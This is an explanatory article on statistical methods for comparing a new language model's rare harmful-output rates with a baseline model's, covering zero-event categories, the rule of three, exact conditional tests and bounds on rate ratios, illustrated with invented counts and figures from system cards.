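# Comparing a model's rare-harm rate with a baseline that shows zero events in some categories

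## Harm counts, baseline models and categories with no events

Developers of large language models test each new model for harmful behaviour before they release it. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each reply breaks the rules on harms such as fraud or self-harm. The evaluator then counts the harmful replies in each category. These counts are hard to interpret alone, so the evaluator usually sends the same prompts to an earlier model, called the baseline model, and compares its counts with those of the new model, called the candidate model.

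The comparison is harder when the baseline model gave no harmful outputs in some category. Zero harmful outputs in a finite sample does not mean that the model's harm rate is zero, and several standard formulas for comparing two rates fail when one of the counts is zero. Particle physicists face a similar problem when they look for a few signal events above a background estimated from a finite count, and some of their methods apply here.

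### Why evaluators compare models category by category

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (6 August 2026), a system card for a ChatGPT update, covers two candidate models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI scored them in eight categories, including extremism, hate, self-harm and gore. The score is the share of conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows, so 1.000 means no harmful outputs. The baseline is the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, then the production model.

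OpenAI built these prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Sol's gore score of 0.765 is therefore little guide to how often users will encounter gore, but it is useful for comparison with the baseline, which scored 0.827 on the same prompts. OpenAI found the difference statistically significant.

An old score cannot replace a fresh run of the baseline model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000 on extremism and 0.904 on hate. In the August card, it scored 0.943 on extremism and 1.000 on hate, so the perfect score moved from one category to the other. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change between cards, and it retests earlier models in their latest versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the caution and uses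 GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline.

Evaluators split the results by category because a model can improve on one kind of harm and get worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as broadly comparable to its predecessor overall, but in long conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single total would have obscured these changes. Remedies also differ by category. Sol scored significantly lower than its baseline on sexual content, and OpenAI's card cites an extra safeguard outside the model for graphic erotic content.

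Splitting harms into categories leaves a small count in each, often zero. In the August card, three successive earlier models scored 1.000 on hate. The June update then scored 0.965 and Sol 0.982. The smallest test set that fits those figures has 57 conversations, with two failures for the June update and one for Sol. Sol looks slightly better than the June update but slightly worse than the May update, which had no failures.

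In the May card, the baseline, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 1.000 on extremism and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943, which is consistent with three failures in 53 conversations against none. OpenAI called the two models comparable based on an exact paired McNemar test. This test uses only the conversations on which the two models differ, and checks whether those split more unevenly than tosses of a fair coin. The probability that all three would go against the newer model by chance is 1/8, or 1/4 if the equally uneven result in the other direction is counted, which is far above the usual threshold of 1/20. Five failures against none would also have missed that threshold, at 1/16, even though that is a failure rate above 9%. With a test set this small, "comparable" therefore covers a wide range of possible differences.

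### An example with five categories

The counts below are invented, and all the methods compared later work on them. Each model gave 10,000 outputs in each category.

| Category | Candidate events (x) | Baseline events (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 42 | 30 |
| Self-harm | 8 | 0 |
| Weapons | 3 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0 | 0 |
| Harassment | 0 | 5 |

An event is one output that the judge counts as harmful in the given category. Self-harm, weapons and extremism are zero-count categories because the baseline model produced no events in them. In the harassment category, the baseline produced events but the candidate model produced none.

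A model's harm rate is the probability that one of its outputs is an event. The evaluator can't observe this probability, so they estimate it by dividing the number of events by the number of outputs. In the fraud category, the candidate produced 42 events in 10,000 outputs, so its estimated rate is 0.42%. A second run of 10,000 outputs would probably give a slightly different count.

The binomial distribution describes how much such counts vary. Suppose each of N outputs is an event with the same probability p, independently of the others (an assumption that often fails in practice, for instance when many outputs answer the same prompt). The probability of exactly k events is then

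$$P(k) = \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

When N is large and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only one number, the expected count λ = Np:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

If a model's true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, then λ = 1 in a sample of 10,000. The Poisson formula gives no events in 37% of such samples, even though the model does produce harmful outputs. It gives one event in another 37%, two in 18%, and three or more in 8%. The binomial formula gives the same figures to the nearest percentage point.

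The baseline and candidate samples can differ in size. The exposure ratio, τ, is the number of baseline outputs divided by the number of candidate outputs, N0/N1. The background, b, is the number of events expected in the candidate's sample if the two rates are equal. Throughout the table τ is 1, so the estimated background for fraud is 30. If the 30 baseline fraud events had come from 50,000 outputs instead, τ would be 5 and the estimated background would be 30/5 = 6.

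A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure whose intervals should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. The actual share is the procedure's coverage. If 1,000 evaluators each repeated the fraud test and computed a 95% interval, but only 800 of those intervals contained the true rate, the coverage would be 80%.

The usual interval for a rate rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. With p̂ for the estimated rate, the 95% interval is

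$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{N}}.$$

For the candidate on fraud, this gives an interval of 29 to 55 events per 10,000 outputs. The interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% allowance for error at each end. An evaluator who only wants to know how high the rate might be can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end. This replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and lowers the upper bound from 55 to 53 per 10,000.

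Tests can also be one-sided or two-sided. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the two rates are equal. On fraud, the candidate has 12 more events than the baseline, and the standard error of that difference (its typical chance variation) is about 8.5 events. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.078, which includes only results where the candidate does worse, and a two-sided p-value of 0.157, which also includes equally large differences in the candidate's favour. Neither is below the usual 0.05 threshold. An evaluator should choose between the two tests before seeing the counts, because the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one and the choice can decide a borderline case.

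### What goes wrong at zero

Two summaries are common when comparing a candidate model with a baseline. The rate ratio is the candidate's harm rate divided by the baseline's. The rate difference is the candidate's harm rate minus the baseline's, with a normal-approximation interval whose standard error combines the variation of both counts. The results for the five categories follow.

| Category | Rate ratio | 95% interval for the difference, in events per 10,000 outputs |
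|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1.4 | −4.6 to 28.6 |
| Self-harm | infinite | 2.5 to 13.5 |
| Weapons | infinite | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| Extremism | undefined (0/0) | 0 to 0 |
| Harassment | 0 | −9.4 to −0.6 |

The ratio for fraud is unremarkable, but the ratios for self-harm and weapons are infinite. They would be infinite whether the candidate had one event or eight, so they can't distinguish weak evidence from strong. An interval around the ratio doesn't help in these categories. The standard interval is calculated on the logarithm of the ratio, with a standard error of √(1/x + 1/y). For fraud it runs from 0.88 to 2.24, but a zero in either count makes the standard error infinite.

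The difference in rates fails less visibly. A count of zero has an estimated variation of zero, so in the self-harm row the baseline adds nothing to the standard error. The interval of 2.5 to 13.5 is the candidate's own interval, and it would be right only if the evaluator knew that the baseline's rate was exactly zero. The problem is worse for extremism, where the interval has no width. Taken literally, this means that the two models have identical rates and that no further testing could show otherwise.

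Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate.

On the small datasets, the normal-approximation intervals fell well below their stated coverage. So did the bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the observed data. Both kinds of interval have zero width when no events are observed, in the bootstrap's case because resampling zeros only produces zeros. The Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that keeps a positive width at zero, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both performed well even on small datasets. The exact Clopper-Pearson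 interval was wider than necessary, so its coverage was higher than stated. All the methods came close to their stated coverage as the datasets grew.

Much of the shortfall in coverage comes from datasets that consist entirely of failures or entirely of successes, because the interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. If the true rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every count of successes from 0 to N is equally likely too, so these datasets make up a fraction 2/(N+1) of the total. That fraction is 50% at N = 3, 18% at N = 10, 6.5% at N = 30 and 2% at N = 100. With three questions, an interval labelled 95% covers the true rate about 50% of the time.

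The collapse also occurs with real models. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for six models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark, and some of the normal-approximation intervals shrank to a point or extended outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

They conclude that the normal approximation is unsafe below a few hundred questions and acceptable with thousands. That advice suits accuracy scores, which tend to lie well away from 0 and 1, but not rare harms, for which the quality of the approximation depends on the expected number of events rather than the number of outputs. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000 outputs, a hundred times the largest size in the simulation, the expected count is 1. The sample contains no events 37% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single point zero. Adding up the Poisson probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the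 true rate shows that a nominal 95% interval contains it only 63% of the time.

### Two separate questions

When the baseline shows zero events in a category, two questions need different methods. The first is how high the baseline's true rate could be. The answer is an upper bound calculated from the baseline's data alone. For zero events in N outputs, the bound is about 3/N at 95% confidence, or 3 in 10,000 in the example. The second question is whether the candidate's rate is higher than the baseline's. Answering it requires comparing both models' counts and accounting for the chance variation in each.

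A comparison of the candidate with the baseline has to allow for chance in both models' counts at once. Checking whether the candidate's count exceeds the baseline's bound allows for chance only in the baseline's count. In the weapons category, the candidate had three events per 10,000, exactly at the bound, but its true rate may be well below that, just as the baseline's may be well above zero.

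In the extremism row, each model's rate could be anything up to about 3 in 10,000. The counts give no reason to think the candidate is worse, but one model could still be several times as harmful as the other.

If a developer requires a new model to be no worse than the last one, it needs to compare the new model with the baseline. A developer that has promised fewer than 1 harmful output in 10,000 needs an upper bound on the new model's own rate, and even 10,000 outputs with no harmful ones are too few to support that promise.

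## The rule of three after zero events

When no events occur in N trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/N. This bound is usually called the rule of three.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. A single output is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and all N outputs are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. At a rate of 2 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 outputs is clean 14% of the time. At 5 in 10,000, it is clean only 0.7% of the time. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean sample has fallen to exactly 5%:

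$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/N, or about 3/N. The baseline model had no events in 10,000 outputs in the self-harm category, so the exact bound is 2.995 per 10,000, and 3/N gives 3 per 10,000.

The upper bound from a sample with zero events is wrong only if the true rate is above it, and at any such rate fewer than 5% of samples that size would have zero events.

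The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. Some analysts estimate the rate after zero events as 1/(N+1), as if the next trial had produced one. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals*, calculated that this figure would have only 63% confidence as an upper bound.

The rule comes from medicine. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, introduced it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% in the largest series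 to 12% in the smallest.

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule of three for samples above 30, though even at 20 it gives an upper bound of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%. They also warn that a higher bound from a smaller series does not mean a higher risk. The same applies to two models tested on different numbers of prompts. A model with no events in 500 outputs has a bound twenty times that of a model with no events in 10,000, only because it was tested less.

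### When 3.7 replaces 3

The 3 in the rule of three comes from a one-sided 95% bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the derivation changes the logarithm to −3.689, so the upper limit becomes about 3.7/N. Bland uses this version in *Detecting a single event* and gives an upper limit of 0.37% after 1,000 cases without an event. The lower limit is zero in either version, and the true rate can't fall below it, so the two-sided interval is really a 97.5% upper bound.

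Both one-sided and two-sided limits appear in AI evaluation, sometimes in the same paper. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a method for detecting faults in a simulated system and recorded no events among 20 components on either of two measures. They reported a one-sided limit of 13.9% for one and a two-sided limit of 16.8% for the other.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided limit can decide whether a system passes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for authorising AI systems, gives a two-sided upper limit of 6.0% for an agent with no violations in 60 runs. The one-sided limit is 4.9%. If the maximum tolerable rate were 5%, the agent would pass only under the one-sided limit, so the evaluator needs to fix both the type of limit and the threshold before the test.

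### Planning a test around zero events

Evaluators can also run the formula backwards, to find how many clean trials a given claim requires. Srivastava's figures, at one-sided 95% confidence, are these:

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many trials. Srivastava therefore wants evaluators to choose the threshold from the tolerable risk first, then derive the sample size from it. If the upper bound is above the threshold, evaluators following the procedure record the claim as unresolved and may not treat it as safe.

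By the rule of three, a perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence that failures are rare. If OpenAI's hate test set has 57 conversations, the smallest number that fits the August scores, a score of 1.000 is still consistent with a failure rate of about 5% on those prompts.

The sample sizes in the table are also minimums because they assume no harmful outputs occur. A model whose true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of producing 2,995 outputs without a harmful one. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. An evaluator who wants to allow for one harmful output needs about 4,740 outputs to support the same claim, and should plan for that from the start. Adding outputs only after a harmful one appears gives the model a second chance to pass, which the 95% confidence level doesn't account for.

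The bound also applies to a single output, while the danger may lie in many attempts at a task with several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what can be concluded from zero events in that case. In their example, an evaluator starts an AI agent ten times from a prepared state at each of four steps, and every run fails. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case for the full task is an 8.8% success rate at each step, which is also Bland's limit for 40 cases without an event. The agent would then pass all four steps in a row about 6 times in 100,000.

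The reassurance this gives depends on what happens after a failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record implies that its chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in deployment than it was in the test, which the test can't check.

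### How far a clean result should shift belief

A developer can't tell from a bound how much more confident to be that a model is safe. To address this, Kaur (2026) compares two hypotheses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The first is that the model has an elevated harm rate, p_u, and the second is that it has an acceptable rate, p_s. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction.

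The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. Multiplying the odds held before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a clean result on n prompts, the ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and compares an elevated rate of 0.001 with an acceptable rate of 0.0005. The probability of zero events is 59% under the elevated rate and 77% under the acceptable one, which gives a ratio of 0.77. A ratio of 1 would leave belief unchanged. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to 44%, because zero events are likely under both rates.

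Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any one result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. The most reassuring result a benchmark can produce is zero harmful outputs, so its ceiling for evidence of safety is the likelihood ratio of that result in the largest run the budget allows. Rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise the ceiling.

The ceiling implies a harm rate below which testing of this kind can't certify safety. If a clean result must bring the likelihood ratio down to τ or less (here an evidence threshold, not the exposure ratio), the largest affordable test has N_max prompts, and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one, then the elevated rate must be at least about

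$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}\,(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 (a clean result must at least halve the odds), p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, no benchmark within the budget can meet the threshold, however varied its prompts. Kaur concludes that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

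The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". An evaluator who can test a million independent outputs lowers the boundary to 1.4 in a million. A stricter threshold raises it. To shift the odds by a factor of ten with 100,000 prompts, the rate must be at least 4.6 in 100,000. The rule of three is a special case of the formula, in which an acceptable rate of zero and a τ of 0.05 give 3/N. Kaur's requirements are heavier at the same threshold because it is harder to tell a harm rate from half that rate than from zero.

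Kaur bases the threshold on how bad each wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds are even to begin with, a result with zero events must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Observing one harmful output also shifts belief about whether the rate is elevated. The ratios below follow from Kaur's formulas for 520 prompts, assuming the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

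| Elevated rate | Ratio after a clean result | Ratio after one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

For very rare harms, finding no harmful outputs barely changes the odds that the model's rate is elevated, while finding one nearly doubles them. The two results change the odds by the same factor in opposite directions when the elevated rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. At that rate, which Kaur calls the crossing rate, finding none multiplies the odds by 0.71 and finding one multiplies them by 1.41. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the sample size, and is about 0.7 in 10,000 for a sample of 10,000.

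Kaur describes zero harmful outputs as stronger evidence than one when the elevated rate is above the crossing rate, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1 in 100. This is easy to misread because, as Kaur notes, one harmful output also favours the safer hypothesis once the elevated rate exceeds twice the crossing rate, since that rate would have produced several. Both ratios are therefore below 1 in the top two rows of the table, where zero harmful outputs favour the safer hypothesis more strongly than one does. The two results favour different hypotheses, with zero as the stronger evidence, only between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

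Evaluators can also get stronger evidence without running more prompts. Suppose a skilled tester's campaign would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1 in 1,000 rate. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence. The evaluator therefore has to measure the campaign's success against a model known to be unsafe and estimate how often it would succeed against an acceptable one.

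### Turning the bound into a comparison

Putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than showing that two models differ. Kaur needs 299 prompts with no harmful events to bound a model's rate at 1 in 100, but about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between that rate and one half as large. The 3/N bound applies to only one model's rate, but it is tempting to compare other models against it because it is often the only number available for a baseline with no events.

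Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, interpret the rule to mean that after no events among n patients, it would be quite possible to see three among another n. The weapons category has these counts, with three events from the candidate and none from the baseline, so on this reading they are unremarkable. It is harder to determine how many events would be remarkable.

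One approach is to treat 3/N0 as if it were the baseline's true rate. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the expected baseline count is then 3 events, and the evaluator calculates how often a Poisson count with that mean would reach or exceed the candidate's total. Six or more events occur 8.4% of the time and seven or more occur 3.4%, so the candidate needs at least seven events for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Self-harm, with eight events, meets this threshold (p = 0.012), but weapons does not (p = 0.58).

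The threshold of seven depends heavily on the value plugged in:

| Rate assumed for the baseline | Candidate events needed |
|---|---|
| 1/(N0 + 1), one event on the next trial | 4 |
| 3/N0, the one-sided 95% bound | 7 |
| 3.7/N0, the two-sided 95% limit | 8 |

All three values describe the same clean baseline, and nothing in the counts favours one over another.

Another approach is to compute a separate two-sided 95% interval for each model and report a difference only if the intervals don't overlap. The baseline's interval runs from 0 to 3.69 per 10,000. The candidate's exact lower limit is the rate at which its observed count, or a higher one, would occur 2.5% of the time. That limit is 3.45 per 10,000 for eight events and 4.12 for nine, so the candidate needs at least nine events before the intervals stop overlapping. On the self-harm counts, this rule leads to the opposite conclusion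 from the plug-in rule.

Both rules produce false positives far less often than their stated rate of 5%. Suppose the two models share a true rate of 3 in 10,000. The baseline then shows no events in 5% of experiments, and the candidate reaches the plug-in rule's threshold of seven events in 3.4%. Both happen together in about 0.17% of experiments. Across all shared rates, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.2% for the plug-in rule and below 0.05% for the non-overlap rule. The plug-in rule is this strict because it uses a rate at which zero baseline events are already unlikely, and then requires an unlikely candidate count as well.

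These figures exaggerate the strictness somewhat, because part of the allowance has to cover experiments in which the baseline does show events. The same fault appears with large counts, where it is easier to measure. If each count has a standard error of s, the difference between them has a standard error of only 1.41s, because independent errors partly cancel. A two-sided 5% test therefore requires a gap of 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s. Requiring two separate 95% intervals not to overlap adds their margins in full, for a gap of 3.92s, which arises by chance about 0.6% of the time. The plug-in rule adds two one-sided margins, for a gap of 3.29s, and its false-alarm rate is about 1%.

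Simulations match this calculation. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, generated pairs of samples from populations with the same mean, and the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time. Intervals of 84% came closest to reproducing a 5% test. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, found a similar result for means. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01, and they can overlap by about half the length of one arm before the p-value rises to 0.05.

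In safety testing, this strictness hides models that have become worse. Suppose the baseline shows no events and the candidate's true rate is 6 in 10,000. The candidate reaches nine events 15% of the time and seven events 39% of the time. A one-sided exact test of equal rates needs only five events, which the candidate reaches 71% of the time.

An upper bound on the baseline's harm rate is cautious when the concern is whether the baseline itself is harmful. In a comparison, it sets the baseline's rate as high as the data allow, which makes the candidate look better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper 95% bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. They recommend carrying forward the full uncertainty about the rate instead of a single pessimistic value.

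### When neither model produced an event

In the extremism category, both models have an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. The ratio of these bounds is 1, but the models may not be equally safe. The candidate's true rate could be 2 in 10,000 and the baseline's 1 in a million, which would make the candidate 200 times as harmful. The reverse would fit the counts equally well. Either true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero, so the data place no upper or lower limit on their ratio.

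More testing doesn't narrow the ratio between the two models' harm rates as long as both counts stay at zero. With a million harm-free outputs from each model, the upper bound on each rate falls to 3 in a million, but the ratio could still be anything.

The data do limit the difference between the rates. For each model, the two-sided limit, here 3.69 per 10,000, falls below the model's true rate in at most 2.5% of experiments, so both limits hold in at least 95%. When both hold, the rates differ by at most 3.69 per 10,000. A developer can therefore report that any increase in extremist output is smaller than about 4 in 10,000 on these prompts, but it can't report that the new model is at most twice, or even a hundred times, as harmful as the old one.

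## An exact test for comparing two small counts

If two models have the same harm rate, an event is equally likely to come from any of the outputs in the two samples. An evaluator can therefore test for a difference in rates by looking at how the events split between the models. In the weapons category, all three events came from the candidate. If the samples are the same size and the rates are equal, the probability of that split is 1/8, the same as getting three heads in three tosses of a fair coin.

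The conditional binomial test compares two small counts using their exact probabilities instead of a normal approximation, so it still works when one count is zero.

### Why the unknown rate drops out

Suppose the two harm rates are equal. The candidate's count, x, then follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the background, b. The baseline's count, y, follows a Poisson distribution with mean τb, because the baseline sample is τ times as large. The counts are independent, so their joint probability is the product

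$$P(x,y)=\frac{b^{x}e^{-b}}{x!}\cdot\frac{(\tau b)^{y}e^{-\tau b}}{y!}.$$

The total number of events, n = x + y, is also Poisson, with mean (1 + τ)b:

$$P(n)=\frac{[(1+\tau)b]^{n}\,e^{-(1+\tau)b}}{n!}.$$

Dividing P(x, y) by P(n) gives the probability of this particular split, given the total:

$$P(x\mid n)=\binom{n}{x}\left(\frac{1}{1+\tau}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\right)^{y}.$$

Every b has cancelled. Statisticians call b a nuisance parameter, an unknown they must allow for but aren't trying to learn about. Given the total, x follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/(1 + τ), the candidate's share of all the outputs.

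The one-sided p-value is the probability of x or more candidate events out of n. In a zero-count category, the candidate already has all the events and no larger count is possible, so the sum has a single term:

$$p=(1+\tau)^{-x}.$$

The number of harmless outputs affects this p-value only through τ. Eight events against none gives p = 0.004 whether each model produced 1,000 outputs or a million.

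J. Przyborowski and H. Wilenski published the test in *Biometrika* in 1940. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) repeats their example, which has the same counts as the weapons category. A seed company finds no dodder, a weed, in a 100-gram sample of clover seed. The buyer then takes another 100 grams from the same sack and finds three dodder seeds. The two-sided p-value is 0.25, so the buyer has little reason to complain.

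OpenAI's McNemar test gave the same 1/8 for three failures against none. If each model answers each prompt once, the two tests always give the same result in a zero-count category, because the models never both fail on the same prompt.

### Results for the five categories

| Category | Candidate / baseline events | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 42 / 30 | 0.097 | 0.19 |
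| Self-harm | 8 / 0 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Weapons | 3 / 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Extremism | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment | 0 / 5 | 0.031, in the candidate's favour | 0.063 |

The self-harm counts are strong evidence that the candidate is worse. The weapons counts are weak evidence, and the extremism counts provide no evidence because there are no events to split between the candidate and the baseline.

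In the harassment category, the one-sided p-value of 0.031 applies only if the evaluator had planned to test for an improvement. A one-sided test for deterioration gives a p-value of 1. The two-sided test falls just short of significance. The normal-approximation interval for the same counts excluded zero, which made the improvement look more certain than it was.

With equal samples and no baseline events, the candidate must have at least five events for significance at the one-sided 5% level, because four events give a p-value of 1/16 and five give 1/32. A two-sided test requires six, compared with seven for the plug-in rule and nine for the non-overlap rule. A larger baseline sample lowers the requirement, and at τ = 5 two events are enough for the one-sided test.

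The derivation treats each count as Poisson, although it is binomial because the number of outputs is fixed. Fisher's exact test is the corresponding test for binomial counts, and the two tests give nearly identical results when events are rare. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) compares 2 events in 17,877 trials with 9 in 16,674. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.0218 to 1.0014 with the Poisson method and from 0.0218 to 1.0012 with Fisher's test. Fisher's test is the better choice when failures are common, as in OpenAI's gore category, where about one conversation in five failed.

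### Bounds on the rate ratio

A developer usually wants to know how much worse the candidate is, as well as whether it is worse. The same binomial distribution can answer this. If the candidate's harm rate is R times the baseline's, an event comes from the candidate with probability

$$\rho=\frac{R}{R+\tau}.$$

The evaluator computes an exact Clopper-Pearson interval for ρ from the split of the events, then converts each end into a rate ratio with R = τρ/(1 − ρ). Krishnamoorthy and Thomson credit this interval to D. G. Chapman, who proposed it in 1952.

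For self-harm, the probability that all eight events come from the candidate is ρ⁸. This equals 2.5%, the allowance at one end of a two-sided 95% interval, when ρ is 0.631. Converting gives a ratio of 0.631/0.369, or about 1.7. In any zero-count category, the lower bound is

$$R_{\text{low}}=\frac{\tau}{40^{1/x}-1},$$

where 40 is 1/0.025. A one-sided 95% bound replaces 40 with 20, which raises the self-harm figure to 2.2.

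| Category | Candidate / baseline events | 95% interval for the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 42 / 30 | 0.86 to 2.3 |
| Self-harm | 8 / 0 | 1.7 upwards, no upper bound |
| Weapons | 3 / 0 | 0.41 upwards, no upper bound |
| Extremism | 0 / 0 | 0 upwards, no upper bound |
| Harassment | 0 / 5 | 0 to 1.09 |

The fraud interval is close to the normal-approximation interval of 0.88 to 2.24. The self-harm interval is more useful than the infinite ratio from simple division. It supports the claim that the candidate's rate is at least 1.7 times the baseline's, a modest claim given a p-value of 0.004. The weapons interval is wide enough that the candidate could be less than half as harmful as the baseline.

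No method with 95% coverage can give a finite upper bound on the rate ratio for self-harm from these counts alone. Suppose a method gave an upper bound of 1,000 whenever the counts were 8 and 0. If the candidate's true rate is 8 in 10,000 and the baseline's is a million times lower, the baseline will almost certainly show no events, and the candidate will show exactly eight in 14% of experiments. The bound is wrong in all of those experiments, but a method with 95% coverage should be wrong in at most 5%. Any other finite bound fails in the same way against a baseline with a low enough rate.

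An upper bound on the ratio therefore requires assuming a minimum baseline rate. If other evidence showed that the baseline's rate was at least 1 in 100,000, the candidate's exact upper limit of 15.8 events per 10,000 would put the ratio at no more than 158. If the baseline's rate were lower than the assumed minimum, the ratio could exceed 158. Bayesian methods can also produce a finite upper bound by treating extremely low baseline rates as improbable before the test.

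Software can report a p-value and an interval that contradict each other. The two-sided p-values above are twice the smaller one-sided p-value, which is consistent with how the interval is calculated. Some programs instead add up the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one. Fay (2026) gives an example in *exactci* using the standard Poisson test in the statistics language R. For 2 events in 17,877 against 10 in 20,000, R gives a significant p-value of 0.042, but its interval for the ratio of the rates is 0.024 to 1.05, which includes 1 (equal rates). Doubling the smaller one-sided p-value gives 0.061, which agrees with the interval.

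The two definitions agree when the samples are the same size, because the splits are symmetrical, but differ when the baseline sample is larger. For two events against none at τ = 5, doubling gives a p-value of 0.056 and the other definition gives 0.028, although the interval starts at 0.94 in either case.

### The dispute over conservatism

The usual objection to the conditional test is that it is too conservative: it raises fewer false alarms than its stated rate allows, and so misses real differences. This happens because counts are whole numbers. With six events in total and equal samples, a 6/0 split has a p-value of 0.016 and a 5/1 split has a p-value of 0.11, so a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of only 1.6%. With fewer than five events in total, no split is significant at the 5% level.

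The test's false-alarm rate falls furthest below the stated rate when harms are rare. With samples of 10,000, a one-sided 5% test gives a false alarm in 1.5% of experiments if both models have a true rate of 3 in 10,000, and in 0.14% if both have a rate of 1 in 10,000. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, recommend the test to physicists because its error rate never exceeds the stated one, but warn that it can be very conservative at low counts.

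One remedy is the mid-p value, which H. O. Lancaster suggested in 1961. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of anything more extreme. For weapons, this halves the p-value from 0.125 to 0.0625, which is still above the threshold. When the baseline count is zero and the samples are equal in size, four events are enough for one-sided significance instead of five. The two-sided p-value for harassment falls from 0.063 to 0.031, so the evaluator would report an improvement.

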